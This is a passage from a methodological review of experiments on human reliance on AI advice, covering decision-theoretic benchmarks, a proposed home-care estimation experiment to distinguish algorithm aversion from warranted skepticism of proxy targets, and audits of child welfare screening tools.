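It makes little sense to blame participants for missing the best decision if they could not have worked out what it was. Hullman and colleagues therefore argue that an experiment meant to show that people decide badly must give them a well-defined decision problem. The problem must specify what is uncertain, what participants can do, what information they see, how that information relates to the outcome, and the scoring rule. Participants must know enough about the problem that a perfectly rational person in their position could find the best decision.

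Hullman and colleagues imagine an experiment in which people decide whether to book each of 20 flights, with help from an AI that predicts delays. Participants know that the AI is right 80 percent of the time. They start with $10 and lose $0.50 each time they book a flight that is delayed or turn down one that isn't. Nobody tells them how common delays are.

The missing delay rate can change the right decision. Suppose the AI correctly identifies 80 percent of delayed flights and 80 percent of punctual ones, and participants have no other information. If half of all flights are delayed, a flight the AI warns about has an 80 percent chance of delay, so participants should turn it down. If only one flight in ten is delayed, the chance after a warning is about 31 percent, and they should book the flight.

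Somebody who thinks delays are fairly rare will therefore ignore a lot of warnings. If half the flights the experimenter chose were delayed, she will seem to rely on the AI too little. But she has reasoned correctly from the AI's accuracy and a sensible guess about delays. At most, she failed to guess how many of the chosen flights were delayed.

Hullman and colleagues looked for this problem in 46 studies from the survey by Lai and colleagues. In 39 of them, the task had a right answer that the experimenters could check, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to find the best decision, and 3 of those did so only in some experimental conditions. Another 25 didn't give enough information, and the remaining 4 didn't describe their instructions in enough detail to tell.

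The studies also tended to judge participants by a different standard from the one they paid them for. In 25 of the 39, the rule for evaluating answers differed from the rule for paying participants, and 14 studies paid a flat reward. Changing the rule can make good decisions look bad. In another version of the flight example, participants gain or lose the following amounts:

| Decision | Flight is punctual | Flight is delayed |
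|---|---|---|
| Book | +$0.50 | −$1.00 |
| Don't book | −$0.50 | +$0.80 |

Under this rule, participants should turn down any flight with more than about a 36 percent chance of delay. Suppose the AI gives a flight a 40 percent chance of delay, and a participant believes it and doesn't book. If the experimenter scores her decision only as a prediction of delay, she will be wrong on 60 percent of flights like this. She may seem to be ignoring the AI even though she is using its forecast correctly.

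Deciding whether a study gave people enough information takes some judgment. In a January 2024 blog post, Jessica Hullman reported an earlier count in which 6 of 35 studies met the standard. The later count of 10 of 39 is slightly more favorable but supports the same conclusion. The sample contains only papers from computing conferences between 2018 and 2021, so the proportion could differ in psychology or economics. It also comes from the survey that Guerdan and colleagues used, so the two reviews aren't independent evidence about the field.

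Hullman and colleagues argue that if an experimenter leaves out information because participants already know something about flights, the experiment partly tests whether participants' existing beliefs match the experimenter's dataset. They accept that such experiments can still be useful. If people randomly assigned to use an AI are more accurate than people without it, the experimenter can conclude that the AI helped. But that doesn't show that the people without it made bad use of the information they had.

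Even when a problem is well defined, a bad decision doesn't show why someone made it. Hullman and colleagues list four ways to lose payoff: starting with the wrong beliefs, misreading the information, updating beliefs incorrectly, and choosing the wrong action given those beliefs. Misunderstanding the instructions can contribute to any of them. Suppose one nurse wrongly believes a model is poor, and another knows it is good but chooses the wrong action because she dislikes using it. They lose the same amount if they give the model's predictions the same weight.

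Defining a problem clearly can also remove what the experimenter hoped to study. In another example, participants see an election forecast and decide whether to vote for a candidate. They earn a bonus if the candidate wins a simulated election, but their votes don't affect the result. Hullman and colleagues point out that if voting cost $0.25 and participants understood the simulation, they should never vote. The problem would have a clear answer, but the experimenter would learn little about why people vote. Similarly, an experimenter can define the nurse's problem perfectly by telling her that only billed hours count. She then has a best weight, but it doesn't depend on her doubts about whether the bills reflect need.

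### Judging reliance by outcomes

Many experiments measure whether people rely on an AI appropriately, which usually means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed take what they call the traditional view, which counts accepting wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting correct advice as under-reliance.

Another 10 studies use a pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, which take account of the person's first answer. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. These measures improve on the traditional view because a person who already agreed with the AI hasn't necessarily relied on it. The remaining two studies assess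 whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the final decision.

All these measures depend on whether the advice turned out to be correct, which people don't know when they decide. Suppose an AI is right 80 percent of the time and a person can't tell which answers are wrong. Her best strategy is to follow it every time. In 100 cases she will follow wrong advice 20 times, and each time counts as over-reliance under the traditional view. Her relative self-reliance will be zero, the worst possible score, although she couldn't have done better.

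The measures can even suggest the wrong remedy. Suppose that each question has only two possible answers and that the same person follows 90 percent of the advice, chosen at random. The table shows what would happen in 100 cases.

| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the advice | 72 | 18 |
| Rejects the advice | 8 | 2 |

She makes 26 errors, and 18 of them come from following wrong advice. Although this suggests she should be more skeptical, rejecting more advice would make her less accurate unless she learned to recognize the AI's mistakes. Following all of the advice would reduce her errors to 20. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes this contradiction in published work. People who do worse with an AI than it does alone seem to rely on it too little, but most of their errors come from following bad advice.

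Measuring only accuracy doesn't solve the problem. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, consider ten yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right about seven. Someone who follows all the advice gets seven right. Someone who rejects all three wrong recommendations and three of the correct ones also gets seven right, but follows only four recommendations. This second person is very good at spotting the AI's mistakes but also rejects too much good advice.

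How often people follow advice is just as hard to interpret by itself. Someone who follows seven of the ten recommendations could make anywhere from four to ten correct decisions, depending on which seven she follows. If she chooses at random, she will get 58 percent right on average, and an intervention that persuades her to follow more advice will make her more accurate even if she gets no better at telling good advice from bad. An experimenter who reported only the gain in accuracy might credit the intervention with improving her judgment.

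### Two ways to lose payoff

Guo and colleagues try to fix these problems by separating how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They look at cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, because when the two agree, we can't tell which one the person followed.

Guo and colleagues first calculate the rational benchmark, which is the best expected payoff from choosing between the participant's answer and the AI's in each case with the information available. They then calculate the expected payoff for someone who follows the AI as often as the participant did, but in the right cases. The difference between these two payoffs is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or not often enough. The difference between the second payoff and what the participant earned is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in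 the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the difference between the rational benchmark and the expected payoff from always following the better of the person and the AI.

They used this method to reanalyze a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the LSAT, a law school admissions test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Only some participants saw explanations for the AI's answers. In all conditions, people and the AI together did better than either did alone, but the explanations didn't improve performance further. Bansal and colleagues suggested that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Explanations had improved people's decisions when the AI was right and made them worse when it was wrong.

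Guo and colleagues found that people followed the AI more often than they should have, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the shortfall in their performance came from following it on the wrong questions. They achieved only a small part of the improvement that combining their answers with the AI's could have produced. Making participants generally more skeptical would therefore have done little good. They needed help recognizing which of the AI's answers were likely to be wrong.

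The size of the discrimination loss is less certain. Guo and colleagues calculated the main benchmark from the same data they used to evaluate participants. This gives the imaginary rational person some benefit of hindsight and makes the benchmark too high. They confirmed their conclusions with a more conservative benchmark that groups similar cases together.

The method is clearly better than judging each decision by its outcome, but it doesn't identify the cause of a reliance loss. A person may follow an AI too rarely because she dislikes it, overrates herself or was never told how accurate it is. The results also depend on the payoff, which Guo and colleagues calculate from what they call the ground truth. In practice, this is the outcome in the dataset, and if that outcome is a poor proxy, the estimates of both kinds of loss can be wrong.

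In a made-up experiment, a child welfare screener reviews old calls and predicts whether each child was later placed outside the home. A tool also predicts placement for each child. The screener and the tool disagree about 100 calls, and exactly one of them is right on each call. The table shows how often the tool is right about placement, the recorded outcome, and how often it is right about whether the child was really in danger. Nobody can distinguish between calls in the same row.

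| Type of call | Calls | Tool right about placement | Tool right about danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family the agency watches closely | 30 | 27 | 9 |
| Caller has important new information | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Other | 50 | 35 | 35 |

The screener follows the tool on the 50 other calls and trusts her own judgment on the rest. Scored on placement, she is right 54 times. With the best strategy, overriding the tool only when the caller has important new information, she would be right 78 times. She could have been right 66 times while still following the tool on only 50 calls, if those had been all the closely watched families and 20 of the other calls. The experimenter would conclude that she got 12 fewer calls right because she followed the tool too rarely, and another 12 fewer because she followed it on the wrong calls.

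If she is scored on which children were in danger, she is right 72 times, no other strategy would do better, and both losses are zero. She overrode the tool for closely watched families because it was good at predicting what the agency would do and bad at predicting which children were in danger. The experimenter cannot discover this, because the dataset records which children the agency placed, not which were in danger. A screener who knew nothing about the proxy and simply disliked the tool's scores for those families would have produced the same data.

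## Experimental designs that could separate them

To tell these two screeners apart, an experimenter would have to change how well placement reflects danger and see whether their decisions changed. The screener who understood the proxy would follow the tool more often once placement reflected danger better, while the one who disliked the tool's scores would keep overriding them. An experimenter can't make this change in a county's records, but can invent a task, set how closely the proxy follows the target of interest, and give some participants the same advice from a person.

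### A task with a known answer

In this made-up experiment, participants play nurses who estimate how many hours of home care a patient will need next month. A field of 50 to 150 dots, one for each hour, appears on a screen for about two seconds. Participants estimate the number, see an adviser's figure, and give a final estimate. The number of dots is itself what participants are trying to estimate, so the experimenter knows the right answer exactly and pays them for getting close to it.

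Without seeing the dots, the adviser predicts the hours that the care agency will bill, using facts in the patient's file such as age, diagnosis and local branch. These predictions are typically 5 hours off. The experimenter adjusts how long the dots stay on the screen until participants working alone are typically 10 hours off. These errors match those in the earlier example of the nurse, so the best weights are the same.

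Every participant sees three sets of 20 patients, in random order, and the quality of the target differs between sets:

- With a sound target, the agency bills exactly the hours each patient needs, and the adviser's figure deserves a weight of 0.80.
- With a noisy target, some branches bill too much and others too little, which lowers the best weight to 0.44.
- With a group-biased target, bills are right for town patients but 20 hours too low for rural patients, whose files have a green tag. Participants should add 20 hours to the adviser's figure for rural patients and then give it a weight of 0.80, as they would for town patients.

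Half of the participants hear that the adviser is an algorithm, and the other half hear that it is a person. To make both descriptions true, the experimenter has a person and a model each use past cases to predict billed hours for several hundred patients, and keeps only the patients for whom the two predictions match.

The experimenter also varies what participants are told about the adviser. Half of the participants under each label learn that the adviser predicts billed hours, and see how far billed hours usually are from needed hours. Practice rounds have already shown them their own typical error, so they have enough information to work out the best weight to give the advice, as Hullman and colleagues require. The other half learn only that the adviser is typically 5 hours off the figures the adviser learned to predict.

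Without disclosure of the target, participants could reasonably give the algorithm less weight because they assume that only an algorithm would predict bills. Disclosure removes this reason, so if the gap between labels then disappears, it probably came from assumptions about the target.

Participants who receive no disclosure can still learn something from the advice. For rural patients, the adviser's figure will be about 20 hours below the participants' own estimates on average. This gap becomes fairly obvious within ten rural patients, and its absence for town patients suggests that the error is the adviser's. The experimenter should therefore analyze the first few patients in each set separately.

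If the weights people give vary with a standard deviation of 0.30, the experiment needs about 140 people per label to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 0.10 between labels. Testing whether disclosure removes a gap of that size requires about 280 people in each of the four groups, or more than 1,100 in total.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what participants should do when they know the target, if only one explanation applies to them.

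| Explanation | Noisy target instead of sound | Algorithm instead of person | Group-biased target | Stated beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted skepticism | Weight falls from 0.80 to 0.44 | No difference | Corrects the advice for rural patients only | Match the evidence |
| Distaste for algorithms | Weight falls, but starts too low for the algorithm | Less weight, even allowing for beliefs | Too little weight for town and rural patients alike | Match the evidence |
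| Unfounded belief that algorithms are inaccurate | Weight falls, but starts too low for the algorithm | Less weight, which beliefs explain | Too little weight for both groups | Too pessimistic about the algorithm |
| Overconfidence | Weight falls, but starts too low | No difference | Too little weight for both groups | Too optimistic about oneself |
| Habitual underuse of advice | Weight falls, but starts too low | No difference | Too little weight for both groups | Match the evidence |
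| Ignoring the target | No change | No difference | No correction | Treat accuracy on bills as accuracy on need |

Distaste and unfounded beliefs both count as algorithm aversion as defined here, but they call for different remedies. Seeing an algorithm's record may correct someone's unfounded belief about it, but may not sway someone who dislikes using the algorithm and already knows that its record is good.

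For rural patients, the usual weight-on-advice measure is the same for a participant who ignores the adviser and one who adds the missing 20 hours to the adviser's figure and finds that the result matches her own estimate.

The experimenter can separate the two by fitting a line to her answers for all the rural patients:

final estimate = (1 − w) × first estimate + w × advice + c

A participant who corrects the advice properly has a w of 0.80 and a c of 16, which is 0.80 times the 20 hours by which the advice is too low. One who ignores the advice has a w and a c of 0. One who trusts the adviser without noticing the bias has a w of 0.80 and a c of 0, so her final estimates are 16 hours too low on average.

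### Why one condition is not enough

Suppose a participant gives the adviser a weight of 0.44 with the noisy target, which is the right weight. In an experiment with only that condition, the participant would look perfectly rational. But if she also uses 0.44 with the sound target, her weight there is 0.36 too low, and she isn't responding to target quality. Someone who always uses 0.80 gives the adviser too much weight with the noisy target, but would look perfectly rational in an experiment with only the sound target.

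Now suppose the weights are 0.60 with the sound target and 0.24 with the noisy one. Both are 0.20 too low, so an experimenter who ran either condition alone would correctly conclude that this participant discounts the advice too much. But she also reduces her weight by 0.36 when the target gets worse, exactly as much as she should. She has understood the target and has some other reason for giving the advice too little weight.

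Comparing the two labels shows whether that reason has to do with algorithms. If people who see the person label also average 0.60 and 0.24, the shortfall isn't specific to algorithms. If they average 0.80 and 0.44, people are discounting the algorithm by 0.20 because of its label, on top of the skepticism that the noisy target warrants.

The size of the drop also gives some information about its cause. Three participants could all give a weight of 0.60 with the sound target and then respond differently to the noisy one.

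| Reason for giving 0.60 with the sound target | Weight with the noisy target |
|---|---|
| Thinks her own typical error is about 6 hours instead of 10 | 0.23 |
| Gives any advice three quarters of the weight it deserves | 0.33 |
| Dislikes the adviser as much as she would dislike an extra error variance of 42 | 0.38 |

The participant with weights of 0.60 and 0.24 therefore looks a lot like someone who overrates herself. A drop smaller than 0.36 also doesn't prove that a person has underestimated the problem with the target. The last participant in the table has fully accounted for the noise, but her weight falls by only 0.22, partly because it started lower.

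The experimenter shouldn't rely on these differences alone, because they are small compared with the variation between people, and distaste might not work like extra error variance. Asking participants how accurate they think their own predictions are is a more direct test for overconfidence.

### Asking people what they believe

After each set of patients, the experimenter picks one patient at random and asks the participant how likely it is that the adviser's figure was within 10 hours of what that patient needed, and how likely it is that her own first estimate was. The questions have to be about need, because a participant asked about the adviser's accuracy in general might answer for billed hours and appear to trust advice that she had good reason to discount.

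The experimenter pays for answers using a proper scoring rule, which gives people the highest expected payoff when they report what they believe. One such rule pays $1 minus the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the figure was within 10 hours and 0 if it wasn't. Someone who believes the probability is 63 percent expects to earn about 77 cents by reporting 63 percent and about 73 cents by reporting 43 percent.

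If errors follow a normal distribution, the correct answers are 95 percent for the adviser with the sound target, 63 percent for the adviser with the noisy target, and 68 percent for the participant. The experimenter can convert each person's answers into typical errors and calculate the weight that would be best if those answers were right. Someone who thinks her typical error is about 6 hours would answer 90 percent for herself instead of 68, which would reveal her overconfidence.

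The table gives made-up averages for participants who know that the target is sound.

| | Person label | Algorithm label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best weight given stated beliefs | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| Weight people gave | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

Different beliefs about the adviser's accuracy explain 0.04 of the gap in weight between the labels, and the remaining 0.08 suggests distaste for algorithms. The difference in beliefs is also unwarranted, because everyone saw the same evidence about accuracy. People also gave the person's advice 0.06 less weight than their beliefs implied, so part of the algorithm's shortfall isn't specific to algorithms.

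Antoniou tried to separate beliefs from tastes by comparing objective and subjective questions. This required guessing which answers people find easier to judge. Asking participants for their beliefs avoids that guess but introduces other errors. A participant who rounds 95 percent down to 90, for example, lowers the implied weight from about 0.80 to 0.73. Rounding matters less in averages than in individual answers, so the experimenter should be cautious about classifying any one person.

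### Experiments that come close

In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) varied the quality of training labels. They told 430 people about an AI that reads facial expressions, then showed them a sample of the faces it had supposedly learned from, each labeled "happy" or "sad". Some participants saw only correct labels, while others saw a sample with half the labels wrong. Participants rated the training data and later their trust in the AI.

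People who saw bad labels rated the data's credibility about 3 points lower on a 7-point scale, and those who found the data less credible trusted the AI less. This suggests that ordinary users can take bad training labels into account when they see them. Telling people that a crowd worker had labeled the faces, or having them label some themselves, made no detectable difference.

Chen and Sundar also showed some participants four examples of the AI's work. In one version it was right about two white faces and wrong about two Black ones. Among people who saw this version, those who found the training data credible no longer rated the AI as more competent and reliable than others did, but they still said they were more willing to act on its judgments.

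The experiment can't show whether people lost the right amount of trust. If half of the happy faces are labeled "sad" and half of the sad faces "happy", the labels contain no information about expression, so advice from an AI that learned only from them would deserve no weight. Participants rated their trust but never used the AI's advice, so they had no chance to give it any weight. They earned a flat $1.50 and were told afterwards that there was no real AI.

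*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that lets people choose the target, meaning whose judgments it predicts. Models that detect toxic comments usually learn the majority opinion of the people who rated the comments, which makes the models less accurate for groups who often disagree with the majority. A standard model's predictions differed from Black raters' ratings by an average of 1.12 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.83 for Asian raters. The *Jury Learning* system predicts how each rater would judge a comment, so a moderator can choose a jury of 12 by race, gender and politics and see its predicted verdict.

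Eighteen online moderators designed juries, and the researchers analyzed 16 of them. The juries had 2.9 times the proportion of non-white members found among the people who had rated the original data. Replacing the standard model with a moderator's jury changed an average of 13.6 percent of verdicts, mostly on comments that raters disagreed about more than usual.

The study didn't measure reliance, but a follow-up with real experts could. An experimenter could show each moderator the standard model's verdicts and treat the verdict of the moderator's own jury as the target. A moderator who cared only about the target would reject about 14 percent of the model's verdicts, nearly all of them on comments where the jury disagreed with the model. Caring about the target would not explain why a moderator rejected 40 percent, spread evenly over all comments.

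Other researchers have hidden an AI's quality without changing its target. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), 330 participants made 30 yes-or-no decisions about skin lesions, loans and fake hotel reviews. They could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, and they earned a bonus for each correct answer. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were bad.

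Some participants saw nothing about the systems' quality, while others saw an accuracy figure. The figure was about 90 percent for every good system, but also for a third of the bad ones, whose poor training data remained hidden. It therefore deserved less trust in groups with more bad systems. On average, a system showing 90 percent would be right about 81 percent of the time with three bad systems, 65 percent with six, and 34 percent with nine. The researchers expected people to be right about 55 percent of the time on their own, so participants who saw the accuracy figures should have delegated when there were three or six bad systems, but not when there were nine.

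Participants delegated less when more systems were bad, but the drop was too small. Across the groups with and without accuracy figures, they delegated about 60 percent of decisions when three systems were bad, 48 percent when six were and 33 percent when nine were. Erlei and colleagues also asked participants how many systems they thought were bad. Participants guessed too many when there were three and too few when there were six or nine, and their guesses barely improved over time. These mistaken beliefs explain some of why delegation fell too little.

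A final group of 30 people saw the accuracy and data quality of all ten systems, so they could identify the only good one with certainty. They almost always chose it when they delegated, but they delegated only 57.7 percent of their decisions and lost the equivalent of about five correct answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish for control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons. Nobody in the experiment could delegate to a person who was right 90 percent of the time, so the results can't show whether people were avoiding AI or avoiding delegation.

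The bad systems were also not much like models trained on a noisy proxy. Random errors in yes-or-no labels pull a model's accuracy toward 50 percent, while these systems were wrong far more than half the time. People might respond less strongly to the milder flaws that proxies usually have.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 2026) varied something closer to an adviser's aims. They used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for work. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. For someone who put friendship above achievement, one adviser recommended going for the friend's sake, another recommended going because it would help the person's reputation, and the third recommended staying home because not overextending oneself keeps a friendship going.

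When people were asked whom they would consult, 40 percent of their choices went to the adviser who shared their values but recommended the opposite decision, 31 percent to the adviser who agreed with them on both, and 29 percent to the one who agreed only on the decision. This could mean that people care more about an adviser's goals than about hearing their own view repeated. But Park and colleagues inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire. Some people who value friendship would still have stayed home to work, and for them the "opposite" recommendation was the one they agreed with.

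Participants then considered using the same advisers for six new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job candidates. They declined to consult any adviser 12 percent of the time, but declined to let any adviser act for them 38 percent of the time. The advisers and tasks were the same in both cases, so the quality of the advice can't explain the difference. Participants may have wanted to keep control, or they may have reasoned that an adviser's mistake does more harm when nobody can catch it.

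| Study | What varied | What participants did | Payment | Human adviser for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Sundar | Quality of training labels | Rated their trust | Flat | No |
| Gordon and colleagues | Whose opinions define the target | Designed a jury | Flat | No |
| Erlei and colleagues | Share of bad systems and what people knew about them | Delegated or decided alone | Bonus for correct decisions | No |
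| Park and colleagues | Advisers' decisions and reasons | Chose an adviser or none | Hourly | No |

Each of these four studies has part of what is needed, but none varies both the quality of the target and the source of the advice, and none has a benchmark for how much weight people should give a prediction of a flawed proxy.

### Adding to the basic design

The experimenter could disclose the target in stages. With the noisy target, participants might first learn only that the adviser predicts bills, then that branches differ in how they bill, and then see billed and needed hours side by side for 20 past patients. A nurse who cuts the adviser's weight to 0.44 at the first stage already had doubts about bills, while one who waits until she sees the 20 cases needed evidence. With only 20 cases, participants could reasonably settle on different weights, because a typical sampling error in the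 estimated mismatch would put the best weight between 0.39 and 0.52.

Repeated rounds with feedback provide another test, because the experimenter can choose which outcome to show. Suppose participants with the noisy target see the billed hours after each patient. Measured against bills, the adviser is typically 5 hours off and the participants 14. Someone who follows the better record will move toward a weight of 0.89, while someone who remembers that she is estimating need will stay near 0.44. If participants see needed hours instead, the adviser is about 11 hours off and the participants about 10, so nobody has a reason to move to 0.89.

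Private information is easy to add. For some patients, participants could read a note saying that a daughter will cover 12 of the hours, which neither the adviser's prediction nor the dots reflect. Participants should subtract 12 hours from their final estimate and leave their weight on the adviser unchanged. Participants who have doubts about the target should give the adviser less weight for every patient in the noisy set, with or without a note. If a participant gives the adviser less weight only when there is a note, she is treating one missing fact as a reason to distrust the whole prediction.

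Real nurses, unlike online participants, may know from experience that bills are a poor guide to need, and would then give the algorithm less weight when nobody tells them its target. If they still give it less weight after seeing that the target is sound in this experiment, they may be following a habit from work. The person label would show whether they discount all advice this way, as the security professionals in Logg and colleagues' study seemed to do.

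Professionals are harder to recruit, but the experiment doesn't need many of them to test the most important prediction. Each nurse sees both the sound and the noisy target, and the weight should change by 0.36 between the two. If the standard deviation of that change across nurses is 0.30, 18 nurses would be enough to detect it easily, but far too few to detect a gap of 0.10 between labels.

### Choosing what to pay for

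*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with AI. Researchers offered bonuses in 52 of them, most often for accuracy, and usually set the amounts without giving a reason. Only 12 studies discussed how payment might have affected the results, and only 5 discussed how they communicated the payment to participants.

Kaur and colleagues propose that researchers first decide what behavior to encourage, then set the base pay, then decide whether a bonus would help and how to calculate it. In the home-care experiment, participants are meant to care about need, so the bonus has to depend on the number of dots. Researchers could check that participants understand this by asking them about the payment before the task starts.

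The size of the bonus also matters. Suppose the experimenter picks one patient at random and pays $5 minus 1 cent for each squared hour of error. With the sound target, a participant who uses a weight of 0.60 instead of 0.80 increases her expected squared error from 20 to 25, which costs her 5 cents. With the noisy target, using 0.24 instead of 0.44 costs her about 9 cents. Many people would give up that much to avoid thinking hard, so a shortfall of 0.20 could reflect very mild distaste or just low effort.

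Some participants should therefore play for ten times as much money. If their shortfall is smaller, the participants playing for less probably didn't think accuracy was worth the effort, or disliked the adviser only mildly enough that 50 cents could overcome it. If it isn't, participants may dislike the adviser more strongly or hold mistaken beliefs, which higher pay alone won't correct. Earlier studies give little guidance about what to expect. Of the studies reviewed by Kaur and colleagues, one found that rewards affected over-reliance on AI, and another found that the amount at stake had no effect on people's trust in a model.

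The experimenter can also change what the bonus rewards. With the noisy target, the best weight on the advice is 0.44 when the bonus rewards estimating need and 0.89 when it rewards predicting bills. A participant who objects only to the target should roughly double her weight when the payment changes. A participant who dislikes algorithms will also increase her weight, but if the adviser is an algorithm, it should still fall short of 0.89. This comparison would also show how many people keep estimating need even when they are paid only for predicting bills.

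If the experiment pays for both beliefs and estimates, a cautious participant could use one to insure against the other, for example by following the adviser closely and also betting that the adviser is inaccurate. The experimenter can prevent this by paying for only one answer, drawn at random from all of them at the end.

### Objections to the design

Participants may guess what the experimenter wants and act on the guess, which psychologists call a demand effect. A participant who reads that the bills are unreliable can tell that she is supposed to trust the adviser less, and may do so to cooperate. Seeing three sets of patients with different descriptions makes the purpose even clearer. The experimenter can check for this effect by comparing only the first set each participant saw, before they knew the target would change.

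A better check is to tell participants about a flaw that sounds bad but should increase their trust. In the earlier example, random typing mistakes in the bills make the adviser seem less accurate and raise the best weight from 0.80 to 0.91. Participants who are trying to please the experimenter will probably lower their weight when they read about the mistakes, while those who have thought about the target should raise it, or at least not lower it. Many honest participants would get this subtle argument wrong, so failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it.

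Participants may also state beliefs to excuse their decisions. Someone who dislikes algorithms might say that this one is inaccurate because that sounds more respectable than admitting the dislike. The scoring rule discourages this only weakly, since misstating a belief by 20 percentage points costs 4 cents. Beliefs would then seem to explain a gap that came from distaste. Asking half of the participants for their beliefs before they see any advice would help, because they would not yet have decisions to justify.

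Excuses are less of a problem when participants know the target. Everyone then has the same evidence about how accurately the adviser predicts need, so any difference between the labels is unwarranted, whether it comes from beliefs or distaste. False answers would distort the estimate of how much comes from each, but they wouldn't change the total difference. Excuses are a more serious problem when the target isn't disclosed, because a participant who claims to suspect the algorithm's target could be telling the truth.

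Finally, participants may not believe the experimenter. Online workers take part in many studies, some of which deceive them, as Chen and Sundar's did with its imaginary AI. Suppose a participant hears that the target is sound but thinks there is a one-in-four chance that it is really the noisy one. Her best weight is then 0.67 instead of 0.80. She would seem to be discounting too much, but her caution is reasonable if researchers have misled her before.

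Showing people evidence works better than asking them to trust a description. Participants could open any 20 past files and compare the billed hours with the dots. The experimenter can also ask how far apart they think bills and need usually are, pay for accurate answers, and calculate each person's best weight from those answers. If people doubt the same evidence more when the adviser is an algorithm, that difference is something the experiment is designed to measure.

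## Judging overrides in real agencies, courts and hospitals

In the dot experiment, the experimenter can check every answer against the number of dots. An agency reviewing its staff's overrides has no equivalent check, because nobody records whether a child was really in danger. The decision under review can also determine whether anyone records the proxy label.

Courts record no outcome for defendants who stay in jail, so an audit of a judge's overrides would cover defendants she released against the algorithm's recommendation but not those she jailed against it. In child welfare, closing a case can also change the outcome. Children are normally placed in foster care only after an investigation, so a low placement rate among closed cases may mean that screeners closed the right cases, or only that no one investigated the families.

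### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A technical fault in the Allegheny tool let researchers see what workers did when the score was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues trace the fault mainly to database queries that wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs. They recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Most of the scores workers saw were right or nearly right. The data cover 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017, excluding those where workers had no choice.

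Workers investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after they started using the tool, but the share they investigated among reports with a corrected placement score of 18 or more rose from 58 to 71 percent.

They also seemed to notice when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score should have been higher and around 30 percent of the rest. Caseworkers then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score should have been higher, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families.

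Workers did less well when the score was too high. They investigated 66 percent of all reports that the tool flagged for investigation by default, and 57 percent of those it flagged by mistake. Below the highest scores, there was no clear evidence that they corrected overestimates.

Among families with a corrected placement score of 18 or more, workers were about equally likely to investigate regardless of the score displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. They could still look up a family's correct history in the county's database, which probably explains how they caught the errors. But someone who ignored the tool and read the records carefully would also have caught them, so the pattern is better evidence of workers' skill than of how they felt about the tool.

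The corrected score is still a forecast of placement or another report, which are proxies for danger. The workers overrode a faulty forecast of these outcomes and chose roughly what the working model would have predicted. That was warranted, but it doesn't show that they were right to override the model when it was working properly. The caseworkers' decisions to open a case are a second check, but the caseworkers worked for the same county and could see the same family histories.

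De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these workers had learned to make decisions before the tool existed, and that newer staff might not catch the same errors. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the risk scores more closely than those of senior workers who had made decisions before the tool arrived. Senior workers may depart from the score because they know more or because they are used to working without it, and the difference in agreement is consistent with both explanations.

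### Why screeners disagreed with the tool

The GroupLens study, by Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues, compared Allegheny workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. It found that the workers' decisions had a smaller gap between Black and white children than that policy would have produced. In April 2022, the county told the researchers that some of their data contained errors and sent them a better version. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations with the new data.

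| | First analysis | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Black–white gap in investigation rates, tool alone | 20.0 points | 17.9 points |
| Black–white gap, workers with the tool | 9.0 points | 7.1 points |
| Accuracy, tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy, workers with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The racial gap changed little between the two analyses. But a smaller gap isn't evidence that workers chose the right cases to override, because random overrides also bring any two groups' rates closer together. The first analysis implies that workers and the tool disagreed about roughly 36 percent of children. If workers had reversed the tool's decision for a random 36 percent, the gap would have shrunk from 20 points to under 6, which is smaller than the gap they achieved.

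The accuracy comparison would have been more useful for judging overrides, but it reversed when the data changed. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their analyses can show whether the workers or the tool were more accurate. The measure of accuracy was also poor. It counted an investigation as correct if the county removed the child within two years or somebody reported the child again within two months, and counted closing the case as correct if neither happened. By this measure, investigating every child or investigating none would be correct for at least half of the children, and none of the figures in the table is much better than that.

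The measure also judges people by the kind of outcome the tool predicts, though they were trying to do something else. Stapleton and colleagues compare this to judging a player at a game she isn't playing.

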